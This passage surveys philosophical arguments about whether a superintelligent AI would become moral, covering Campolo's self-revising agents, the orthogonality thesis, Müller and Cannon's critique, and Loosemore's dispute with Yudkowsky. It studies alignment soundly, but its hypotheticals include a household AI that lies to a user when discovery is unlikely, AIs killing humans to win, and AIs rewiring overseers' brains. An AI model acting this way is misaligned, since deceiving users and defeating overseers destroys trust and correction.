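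Developers could also test the reasoner instead of the conclusion. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes Carl Shulman's plan for doing this. Developers would build several AIs that reason in different ways, with some relying more on intuition and others on simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about philosophy. People seem to know some things they cannot check, such as that stars beyond the visible universe still exist, so good reasoning on checkable questions may carry over to philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

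Shulman's plan would help if most philosophical mistakes came from bad reasoning. But two careful reasoners can start from different intuitions, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan might then fail. One AI might start from the intuition that pain is bad only because people mind it, and another from the intuition that losing the ability to mind pain would be a harm. Both could have perfect records in chemistry and forecasting and still disagree about the drug.

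A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* wanted philosophers to seek more contact with reality, and said building a company had clarified their own values more than reading or thinking could have. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had answered that way. The commenter also suspected there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai thought this was possible and wished more people would study it.

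An anti-realist who replied to Dai's draft argued that people have to commit to some basic assumptions about how to reason, because otherwise their reasoning will never end. Dai asked why they should commit now, when people may later be able to learn what each set of assumptions would lead them to believe after a hundred years of thought. Programmers can only partly follow this suggestion to wait, because even a goal defined by reflection requires them to choose in advance whose reflection counts.

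## The argument that a general reasoner would conclude that suffering is bad

Programmers could let the machine reflect for itself instead of choosing whose reflection counts. On this view, nobody needs to specify human values, because an agent that reasons well about everything else will also work out what matters. It would learn that the woman's pain is bad much as it learned what causes the pain.

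The philosopher Peter Singer suggests something like this in his 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do*. He argues that beings with highly developed reasoning are better able to take an impartial view, in which their own interests count for no more than anyone else's. If so, he thinks there is "some reason to believe" that superintelligent beings will do as much good as they can, even if nobody makes a special effort to ensure it.

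Supporters of the idea often compare ethics to mathematics. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but people gained a general ability to reason that they could also apply to prime numbers and infinite sets. Some moral realists think people used the same ability to discover moral truths. On this view, a machine clever enough to take over the world would have to be good at mathematics, and it would be odd if it could reason very well about every subject except ethics.

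The comparison with mathematics has a weak point, because a false mathematical belief usually contradicts something else, which lets a careful reasoner catch it, but a false moral belief may contradict nothing. One moral realist who rejects the argument compares all possible beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together well. Reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby centre, but nothing distinguishes the centre that contains the true beliefs. Anyone who expects very different agents to reach the same beliefs has to explain why they would.

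### Working out what a complex goal means

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, attempts an explanation that starts from an agent's own goal. His example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Although the goal sounds simple, nobody has said exactly what counts as a paperclip, so it is unclear whether to include staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap at the first use. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, a world without paper or people contains no paperclips, and the machine is much less dangerous. Programmers cannot answer all such questions in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

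Petersen describes a problem for a machine that corrects its own goal, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects the goal against some deeper standard, that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. Petersen proposes using coherence as the standard, meaning how well all the machine's beliefs and goals fit together when none of them is beyond revision. For example, a machine that learns that a certain material doesn't exist has to give up the goal of making paperclips from it. People seem to do something similar when they start with a vague wish to be happy and spend years working out what that involves.

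Coherence alone does not make an agent ethical. Petersen accepts Allan Gibbard's point that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. He therefore adds an argument about how an agent relates to its own future, using a character that Sharon Street developed from an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. (Street was actually defending the rationality of such indifference, and described a stranger version of it that Petersen agrees is coherent.)

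A piece of software can be copied, merged or replaced, so it has no sharp boundary between its future self and another agent that carries on its work. Their shared purpose is what continues. Petersen then applies the argument to the machine's past. The machine got its purpose from its designers, so it should ask what they wanted paperclips for. The designers' own purposes are mixed up with those of other people, and the machine will find no sharp boundary there either. It ends up looking for the most coherent way to satisfy the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks plausibly "just is ethical reasoning". Since almost every creature that can suffer wants not to, such a machine would presumably treat the woman's pain as something to prevent.

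The backward step is the hardest to accept. An agent has a practical reason to cooperate with its successors, because its plans depend on them. But its designers have already done their part, and it can usually succeed without respecting what they wanted. Caligula could cooperate with his future selves and with every copy of himself, and go on torturing everyone else. Petersen also allows an exception. If programmers specify an object's alloy, shape and size precisely enough, a machine that maximises the number of these objects may have nothing left to work out about its goal. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

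In his next paper on the subject, *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen asks much more of the programmers and calls the comfort offered by his earlier argument "pretty cold". He now says that an agent cannot seek coherence for its own sake, because coherence has to satisfy some values that are already in place. He would give the agent many simple ones, such as rewards for smiles, laughter, reports of happiness and an absence of coercion. No single reward would be worth sacrificing the others for, and the agent might eventually guess that happiness underlies most of them.

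The agent's conclusions then depend heavily on how it combines these values. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Suppose Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen calls the choice of starting values and their mixture "the recipe problem", and warns that with a superintelligence there would probably be no chance to correct a first error. Little remains in this version of the claim that nobody has to specify values, although the agent still works out for itself what the values imply together.

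### A scientist without moral instructions

In *Naturalism and AI alignment* (2021), independent researcher Michele Campolo proposes a test of epistemic naturalism, the view that people can learn right and wrong by observing the physical world, much as they learn other scientific facts. Researchers would build a "Scientist AI" that uses the scientific method to develop accurate models of the world. They would give it no moral instructions, and it could lack emotions and the usual human biases.

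After the AI had learned a great deal, the researchers would search its knowledge base. Finding statements roughly like "pain is bad" or "well-being is intrinsically valuable" would be evidence for naturalism. If they found no such statements, or only a summary of human preferences, naturalism would lose credibility. They could then change the design and run the test again, which nobody can do with the history of human ethics.

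A commenter pointed out that the knowledge base might contain no sentences, only numbered features connected to each other. The machine might have a couple of hundred overlapping features for what English calls "murder". Campolo replied that he knew about this difficulty and that it was why he was more interested in an agent that acts on its conclusions.

Even a scientist's clearly worded note that "pain is bad" might only be shorthand for "animals avoid pain" or "people think pain is bad". To tell the difference, researchers would have to look at how the machine uses the statement. If it treats the statement as a reason to prevent pain even where nobody has expressed a view, that would be better evidence than the words alone.

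Later in 2021, in *From language to ethics by automated reasoning*, Campolo conjectured that an AI with enough knowledge of the world, expressed in ordinary language, could become ethical just by reasoning, without feelings, empathy or social drives. He added that if many such AIs, with different designs and different starting knowledge, concluded that nothing is valuable, this would count against the conjecture, and people should accept that morality is subjective and centred on humans.

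### Agents that rewrite their own evaluations

Campolo often asks readers to imagine building an AI in the year 1500 that could explain why witch hunts are a terrible idea. An AI that only learned the values of the people around it might well have joined the hunts. *Free agents* (2023) describes a design that he hopes would do better.

The agent models the world as a network of states joined by actions. It also has an evaluation, *f*, which gives each state a number, and it tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer chooses the first version of *f*. The agent can also perform "mental actions" in a private workspace, such as recalling something, comparing two things or changing a stored symbol. It learns to use them as it learns any other action, because thinking helps it get what it currently values. A series of mental actions can also replace *f* with a new evaluation,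 which depends on the old one, on what the agent knows and on how it has learned to reason.

Campolo uses a robot to show that this needs nothing mysterious. Its programmers give it fixed rules for acting and, for fun, a rule that makes it believe yellow is the most important colour. At first the belief has no effect, because the action rules decide everything. But the robot also has a mechanism that compares its actions with its beliefs about value. When the two conflict, the mechanism makes the robot act on the belief and then rewrites the old rule. Eventually the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones. To get a free agent, the designers replace the rule about yellow with whatever beliefs about value the agent reaches by its own reasoning.

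One reader could not see how this differed from an ordinary maximiser, and thought it only moved the problem from finding a safe goal to finding a safe process for learning one. Campolo agreed that people could describe the whole process as pursuing one fixed goal, just as they could describe it in terms of physics, but thought it more useful to describe the goal as changing. The design does make a practical difference, because a free agent, unlike a machine with a fixed goal, has a mechanism through which concluding that pain is bad could change what it does.

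The same mechanism could also make things worse. Petersen warns of "thinkful wishing", in which an agent changes its goals to fit the world instead of changing the world, like someone who decides that grapes out of reach are probably sour. A free agent that found it hard to relieve pain might be tempted to decide that pain didn't matter much.

Petersen and Campolo expect a clever machine to become ethical only if it can apply its general reasoning to its own goals and its conclusions can change its behaviour. Petersen's agent meets these conditions because its goal is too vague to pursue without further thought, and Campolo's because it has an evaluation that it can rewrite.

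Whether the agent must be conscious is less settled. Campolo's 2021 conjecture did not require consciousness, but his 2025 post was titled *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*. The agents he has in mind can feel good and bad. Accurate beliefs help them get what feels good, so they learn to reason reliably and to act on the results. They know from their own experience what suffering is like, and they can work out that others suffer too. He suspects that some unconscious agents also have the properties that make the argument work, but he could not yet list those properties.

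To support the step from one's own suffering to other people's, Campolo asks the reader to imagine a button that would spare them a great deal of suffering, and then one that would spare a stranger. He stipulates that the reader will feel no guilt, sympathy or satisfaction about the stranger. He hopes that most readers would push both buttons, and takes this as a sign that the same reasoning applies in both cases and does not rely on a peculiarly human emotion. He says the example proves nothing. It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a lifetime of sympathy has shaped the reader's judgement, and setting sympathy aside during a thought experiment does not undo that. An agent without that history might push only the first button.

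The agent might also decide that nothing matters. Campolo answers that it could not be certain of this, and that even a small doubt would be enough to guide it. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that nothing matters and 1% sure that suffering is bad. If suffering is bad, pushing the stranger's button is worth 100. If nothing matters, pushing and not pushing are both worth 0. The expected value of pushing is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the agent pushes.

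This argument works against nihilism but not against the view that suffering is good. If the agent also gave that view a 1% chance, with the same amount at stake, the two possibilities would cancel out. Campolo thinks such views deserve much less credence, because human intelligence is fairly general and no human tradition has produced convincing arguments for them. That may be reasonable, but it uses human opinion as evidence about value, and the agent would need a reason to trust that evidence. An agent that pushes the button would also be acting only as a precaution, without having concluded that suffering is bad.

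### From competing impulses to a preference for reasoning

In April 2026 Campolo published *From nothing to important actions*, a fuller account of how an agent might come to be guided by its own reasoning. He begins with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a "wanton", a creature that acts on its desires but has no preference about which of them moves it. Frankfurt counted animals and very young children as wantons.

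Campolo represents each impulse as a list of numbers, one for each available action, which show how strongly the impulse pushes towards that action. The creature adds up the lists and does whatever has the highest total. Take a very hungry and slightly thirsty animal that comes across water while searching a maze for food. Invented numbers show how its judgement can decide the matter:

| | Keep looking for food | Stop to drink |
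|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 5 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 1 |
| What seems worth doing | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The animal drinks. Without its judgement of what seems worth doing, the totals would be 5 and 1, and it would keep looking for food. Removing hunger or thirst would not change the result, so reasoning is the main cause of what it does.

If such a creature's reasoning becomes general enough, it will eventually reason about itself. It notices that several impulses push it in different directions, that its own judgement is one of them, and that it would sometimes have acted differently if it had reasoned differently. It may then ask whether its judgement could be wrong, and whether to follow it at all. To answer, it uses habits of thought it picked up while solving other problems, such as noticing uncertainty and thinking for longer when that would help. Campolo expects it to decide that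 it is better to act on reliable ways of finding out what is worth doing than on habit or impulse. It then has a preference about which motives it acts on, so it is no longer a wanton.

In his new account, Campolo derives a preference for reasoning but assumes what that reasoning will conclude about suffering. He takes it for granted that the agent belongs to a class whose members, once they know enough and have thought for long enough, agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing. He is open about this assumption and refers readers to his earlier posts for the arguments.

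Campolo describes two ways the agent could arrive at the preference, and they depend on the assumption to different degrees. In one, the agent just compares reliable reasoning with its other impulses. An agent that thought counting grains of sand was most worth doing could do the same and become a more careful counter. In the other, suffering already seems so important that the agent wonders whether some things are bad in themselves, and so looks for reliable ways to find out. Campolo also relies on the assumption when he argues that the agent's reasoning is fairly reliable. Part of his evidence is that the agent reached the conclusion about suffering, which wouldn't persuade someone who doubted that conclusion.

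Campolo expects readers to doubt at least one of the steps. He replies that the account only has to be approximately right, because an agent could reach the same conclusion by other steps, and designers could direct its attention to the right questions. He thinks the account already describes some people, especially moral philosophers, who began life as babies driven by impulse. He adds that any real AI will pick up human biases from its designers and its data, which will make it more likely to care about suffering.

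The last reply helps someone who only wants a well-behaved machine. But the more the human data push the machine towards a conclusion, the weaker its agreement is as evidence of where reasoning leads by itself. Campolo recognises this difficulty. He has proposed training a model without ethical philosophy and has begun testing his ideas on existing language models. He has no formal definition of the reasoning involved, though he hopes the account could eventually become a theorem.

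### What would count as evidence about value

Roger Dearnaley, who thinks a value learner needs the skills of a good scientist, asked what a free agent would treat as evidence. Suppose it finds that one culture admires people who bear pain in silence and another thinks they are foolish. These attitudes are some of the best evidence available if morality depends on culture, but at best a source of error if moral truth is the same everywhere. The agent has to know which is true before it can learn from them. It could stay uncertain about that too, but human philosophers have not settled such questions in thousands of years, so Dearnaley suspected that the agent would have to be superhuman.

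Campolo replied that both could be partly true. Some basic claims might hold in every culture, for instance that reducing everyone's pain is better than maximising it, while others might depend on where people grew up. Researchers could run free agents in different environments, with different starting biases, and see how much their conclusions overlapped. He also accepted that an agent with no direct access to moral truth might have to rely on human intuitions as the most reliable available. An agent that did so would be much closer to an ordinary value learner than to an independent judge.

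Another commenter accepted that early AI systems might well do philosophy, but did not expect them to reach the right answers. In the commenter's view, every moral theory so far would be catastrophic if an AI in control of the world followed it strictly, is too vague to follow, or depends on the intuitions of whoever is speaking. The commenter's example of a catastrophic theory was classical utilitarianism, which might require the AI to kill everyone. The commenter asked how philosophical reasoning was supposed to track the truth.

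Campolo responded to the danger by saying that nobody has to give the agent any power. It could be a chatbot, and it would still be useful if it pointed out that some human preferences made no sense or that people had overlooked something valuable. This deals with the risk of catastrophe fairly well, at least while the agent is only talking, but it doesn't help people decide whether to believe what the agent says.

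He suggested defining truth in terms of tasks. If planting a false belief in a machine's model of the world makes the machine fail at a task, the original belief was true for that task. Beliefs that pass this test across many different tasks are simply true. This works for electromagnetism, because a machine with the wrong theory will build radios that don't work. But it is hard to think of a task that a machine would fail because it wrongly believed that pain didn't matter. It could still predict the woman's behaviour, treat her back and design better painkillers. The obvious exception is the task of doing good, and nobody can judge the machine's performance there without already knowing what is good.

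### Whether different reasoners would agree

Agreement may be the best evidence available if there is no independent check. If agents with very different starting points reached the same conclusion, one explanation would be that they had discovered something true. Campolo sees human history as an early sign of such convergence. He cites a 2016 paper in which the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that moral views have moved over time towards recognising people as equals, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion.

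A commenter doubted that this differs from a random walk, because the people at the end of the process would have approved of whatever direction values had taken. Writers in a world that had become more oppressive might celebrate how loyal everyone had become to family, race and country, even though they would not praise the oppression itself. Campolo replied that many ethicists in such a world would probably object that equality and dignity had suffered, whereas few ethicists today deny moral progress because patriotism has declined. He added that some trends, such as growth in steel production, cannot be presented as moral progress.

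His reply shows that the label "progress" has some meaning, but it doesn't answer most of the objection. Today's ethicists are products of the change they are judging, so they would be expected to approve of it under either explanation. The same commenter added that humans may agree because they are alike. Any two people have so much in common that human values could be far from arbitrary, even if the values of intelligent agents in general could be almost anything. Sociopaths provide some evidence for this. The commenter recalled stories of attempts to teach them to care about others, after which they understood other people's values better and used that knowledge to manipulate them.

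Campolo answers that nobody knows what such people would do if they knew far more than any human has known. He asks whether the most immoral person imaginable would be unchanged after a week of living through the worst experiences in human history. The person might change, but nobody can run that experiment, and the experience might have altered the person's motives directly instead of giving them better reasons.

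The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig also expects a superintelligence to reconsider its goals, but he is less sure where this would lead. If there are objective facts about what agents should do, he thinks the superintelligence would discover them and act accordingly. If values are products of an evolutionary history, it could develop values quite unlike human ones, because its history would be different. And if all values are arbitrary, it might adopt some goal at random or do nothing.

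Researchers could at least vary the starting point of artificial agents. Campolo expects some convergence but doesn't know how much, and says that the more of it he sees in experiments, the less he will care about the first evaluation. The most informative agents would be those least inclined to agree with him, such as one that began by valuing other people's pain and had never read any human ethics. He allows that an agent rewarded at first for selfish behaviour might need more time, more experience or outside guidance before it reached the same conclusion. If it needed guidance, its change of mind would be much weaker evidence that reasoning alone leads to it.

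## Whether understanding human values gives an agent a reason to act on them

Campolo's agents can act on what they conclude about suffering because their designers give them a way to revise their own goals. An agent that can't revise its goals might learn everything about what people value, and even agree that pain is bad, without changing what it does. Many people who study AI risk expect this of any machine unless its designers specifically prevent it. Their main argument is the orthogonality thesis.

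### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's (2012) thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also points out that the thesis does not make it easy to give a superintelligence the goal its designers want.

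Armstrong says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. With those exclusions, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. For AIs that people could actually build, he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's possible final goals.

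Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they made. People could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without much difficulty, and they would still remember to eat. The weak form is that, since people could solve this problem for pay, some possible agent solves it because it wants paperclips. The strong form is that this agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or bad at thinking about itself. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because it wasn't intelligent enough to notice that they were pointless.

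Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was much too high if the thesis meant that agents with any goal could be as efficient as the best possible agent. He suggested that perhaps only some goals remain stable in a powerful AI, such as goals about its own sensory input. He did not find this reassuring, because he expected the goal of promoting human values to be less likely to remain stable than the goal of making paperclips.

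Armstrong repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, but his best argument is based on trying to build a counterexample. Suppose engineers have an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions and does so accurately. They connect it to a much simpler AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The simple AI asks the oracle what each of its possible actions would lead to, then takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two are a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why its predictions would fail when the simple AI asked for them.

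### An agent that predicts moral judgements and nothing more

David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A woman may believe that a tablet will stop her pain, but she takes it only if she also wants the pain to stop. If Hume was right, an AI could likewise believe that her pain is bad without wanting to help her.

This claim differs from Hume's better-known one about *is* and *ought*. Even if somebody proved that suffering is bad, the proof would not show that every agent who understood it would care.

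Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation. A moral belief might give an agent some motivation, but a stronger standing desire could override it. An agent might also never form the beliefs that supposedly motivate, however intelligent it is. Or a machine might plan superbly even though nothing in its internal design corresponds to a human belief or desire.

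To see how an agent could understand morality and remain unmoved by it, suppose the household AI's manufacturer gives it the goal of maximising the number of tablets the woman takes over the next hundred evenings. The AI can predict perfectly what she, or anyone else, would say about any moral question. It can either tell her truthfully that the risk of addiction is small, after which she will take a tablet on 87 evenings, or tell her falsely that untreated pain will damage her spine. If she believes the lie, she will take a tablet every evening. If she discovers it, she will do so on the first day, conclude that the AI has wronged her and take none.

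With a 20% chance of discovery, the lie is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 tablets, so the AI tells the truth. With a 5% chance, the lie is worth 95 tablets, so the AI lies. Someone who saw only the first case might easily think the AI was honest. The AI understands and uses her values equally well in both cases, but her moral judgement affects the calculation only because it might make her throw the tablets away. Adding the belief that lying to her really is wrong would not change either number, unless the designers had given that belief some role in choosing actions.

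The Arbital entry argues that being clever would not lead the AI to conclude that its values were less justified than hers, because it has no rival theory of ethics to compare with hers. It chooses actions by predicting which will lead to more tablets, which is a purely factual question, and never by judging which is better. If it rewrites its own code, it chooses the new code the same way.

A sceptic could object that this style of argument for orthogonality would also prove that a superintelligence might believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky accepts this objection to the crudest version of the argument, which says that the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain almost any kind of mind. The objection is weaker against the rest of his case, because an agent that got its sums wrong would be bad at engineering, whereas an agent that wanted paperclips could predict as accurately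 as anyone else which policies would make people happy.

### Why it would keep its goal

An intelligent agent could presumably change its goal, so the argument also has to explain why it wouldn't. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Gandhi, who doesn't want people to die and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them.

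There are exceptions when adopting a new goal would serve the old one. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. It offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it comes across if the captive refuses. The captive changes its goal because this leads to more paperclips. Bostrom mentions less dramatic cases, such as an agent that adopts the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

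The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper standard. Häggström replied, as in one half of Petersen's dilemma, that the deeper standard would then have been the machine's real goal all along. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

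It seems safe enough to assume that understanding human values does not by itself give a formally specified agent a reason to act on them, because the agent makes every decision according to the goal its designers wrote. This is much less clear for other kinds of agent.

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for AI risk also requires a second meaning. They reconstruct the case as an argument from two premises to the conclusion that superintelligent AI threatens human survival. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis.

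Müller and Cannon accept each premise, but under different meanings of "intelligence". The first seems plausible if a superintelligence is an agent that far surpasses humans in nearly all mental abilities. But humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. A person raised to value only paperclips could come to think this was a mistake. A superintelligence in this sense should be better at such reflection, which makes the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, doubtful. That thesis is plausible if intelligence is only skill at reaching a given goal, but then it is unclear why the machine would be so dangerous.

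A chess program chooses moves far better than any human, but it poses no threat because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. An AI that could take over the world would have to think like the general. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an AI that could consider bribing its opponent would be unable to ask whether winning matters.

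Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Believers in AI risk expect it to think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Apparently they do not expect it to think that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first two thoughts but not the others.

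Häggström replies that the AI can have all these thoughts, but being able to consider a claim doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is *less* likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "utility" means the number of Go games won, and the AI is right to reject it. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the AI may well accept the claim but still has no reason to care.

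In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one commenter offers a thought experiment that makes the paper's Go program seem less strange. Readers are asked to imagine that someone has locked up the rest of humanity and put the reader in a simulation where all the other characters are unconscious. If white wins a Go game in the simulation, everyone goes free, and if black wins, everyone is tortured forever. The reader would bribe and threaten the other characters to help white win, and would find it absurd that anything could matter more than the game, without having become less intelligent or lost the ability to think about ethics. The commenter acknowledges that the example works only because the reader cares about the prisoners, but an AI could care about the game directly.

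In a comment in that discussion, Müller and Cannon took the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent *cannot* consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than a world with more pain. Others replied that the thesis doesn't limit what an agent can consider, and means only that considering something need not motivate the agent. One of them, a firm moral realist, thought a paperclip maximiser could work out that making paperclips was wrong and keep making them. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the same defence in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, arguing that a superintelligence may know which goal is morally right and be able to adopt it, but in most situations has no instrumental reason to do so.

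These replies seem to defeat the argument as Müller and Cannon state it. Müller and Cannon considered moral insight without moral motivation, but objected that it is an extra assumption that needs its own defence. Some philosophers, including Kant, have held that someone who really knows what is right is thereby motivated to do it. The objection is not fair, because the case for risk needs only a real chance that the superintelligence people build will be unmoved by morality, not a guarantee that every superintelligence would be.

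According to Häggström, intelligence alone would make an AI moral only if three claims were true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it is compelled to follow it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Someone who gave each claim an independent 50% chance would give all three a 12.5% chance. But he thinks the combination could be true, and says his argument about the paperclip maximiser would mostly fail if it were.

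Even if understanding human values gave an AI a reason to act on them, that might not save us. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have a strong reason to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discusses a compromise for the case where humans could still choose the AI's goal: the AI would devote almost all of the accessible universe to pleasure and leave the Milky Way to people.

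Bostrom also says that orthogonality can hold even if some facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, since an agent could be brilliant at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. This protects the thesis by keeping the definition of intelligence narrow. A wider definition doesn't make anyone safer, though critics might call the narrow one a trick. Yudkowsky argues that if a machine can build structures that capture a star's entire energy output, it makes no practical difference whether philosophers call it intelligent.

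There are also positions between the two extremes. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere according to the orthogonality thesis, but in only one place according to the Tall Order. If there were instead a moderate number of places where it could settle, designers would need to start the AI close to a good one. A commenter on Müller and Cannon's paper gave the example of an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist, who could both become much more intelligent without changing sides because their loyalties come from history, not logic. Agents might abandon other combinations of values after examining them closely.

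Commenters in the same discussion also considered which agents would reflect in this way at all. One compared an AI with a programmed utility function to a traveller with a map and a route finder, who doesn't need to puzzle over landmarks as a lost person does. People may agonise over their goals partly because they don't know what they are. Another commenter replied that this is true only of agents whose designers have given them an explicit utility function. That limits the argument, but it still applies to formally specified agents.

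### Whether a dangerous AI would misread its instructions

A separate objection is that a superintelligence would at least understand what its makers *meant*. The argument began with Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build an AI that values signs of human happiness. Yudkowsky warned that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard called this contradictory, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He expected anyone who could build a superintelligence to be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any person.

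Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replied that an AI can easily tell the two apart and still put them in the same category, because training examples don't determine which differences matter. For example, there are 2^4 = 16 possible black-and-white pictures of four pixels, and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Labelling ten of the pictures still leaves 2^6 = 64 ways to sort the other six. For pictures 256 pixels square, there are 2^65,536 possible images, so no realistic set of labels comes close to fixing the category. The AI's way of generalising determines which of the remaining categories it uses, but the right one depends on what people want.

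New technology also creates cases that earlier labels could not settle. Even if the ancient Greeks had photographed living and dead people, an AI could not have learned from those photographs whether switching off life support is murder. A perfect recogniser of human smiles would not have made Hibbard's AI safe either. The AI could get smiles only by pleasing people while it was weak, but once it was powerful, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles.

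Hibbard assumed that the part of the AI that stores its goal would be as discerning as the rest. Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would train the happiness recogniser early and fix it in place, and that the AI would then maximise the recogniser's output, whatever else it had learned since. If Yudkowsky is right about the design, the AI's later understanding of happiness would not change its goal.

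Richard Loosemore (2014) thought that nobody would build such a machine. The title of his paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, refers to a scenario in which an AI programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip. Loosemore argues that the AI would know its reasoning is fallible, because its concepts have vague edges, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. If the programmers objected that the drip is exactly the kind of absurd result that such errors produce, the AI could go ahead only by treating its conclusion as infallible while knowing that it is not.

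Loosemore blames this on one type of design, in which the AI stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates how well each plan satisfies them. He prefers systems made of many small elements that keep adjusting to satisfy a large number of weak constraints at once. Such a system would spread its goals through the same network as its knowledge, so many constraints would count against a plan that clashed with everything it knew about people. He says that humans, who then numbered about seven billion, are working examples of this design, and that no system of the first type had reached a human level.

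Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about adding code that checks the AI's plans against the programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea but not sufficient, because an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore found this odd, because an AI that has to check with the programmers before it acts should have asked them before rewiring their brains. Loosemore appears to have thought of the check as a step the AI must complete before acting, while Yudkowsky thought of it as one more quantity for the AI to maximise.

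Loosemore is right that an AI should doubt surprising conclusions, but doubt helps only if the conclusion is a mistake by the AI's own standard. The programmers' protest is good evidence that they wrote the wrong goal, but not that the drip will fail to maximise pleasure. The protest would give the AI a reason to stop if its goal referred to the programmers' intentions, but not if its goal referred only to pleasure. In the 2014 paper, Loosemore predicts that the AI would notice the contradiction in its design and make itself safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, another version of the essay, says only that the result would "probably" be safer.

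Rob Bensinger made a similar point in 2013 with the image of a genie that knows what its owner wants but doesn't care. He was answering the argument that friendly AI must be easy because an AI that cannot understand the instruction "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and one that can understand it need only be given the instruction. Bensinger replied that an AI can understand the instruction without having a goal that refers to that understanding. In his picture, as in Yudkowsky's, programmers write a goal and the AI pursues it to the letter. Critics have objected that his argument therefore has little bearing on systems whose goals nobody writes by hand.

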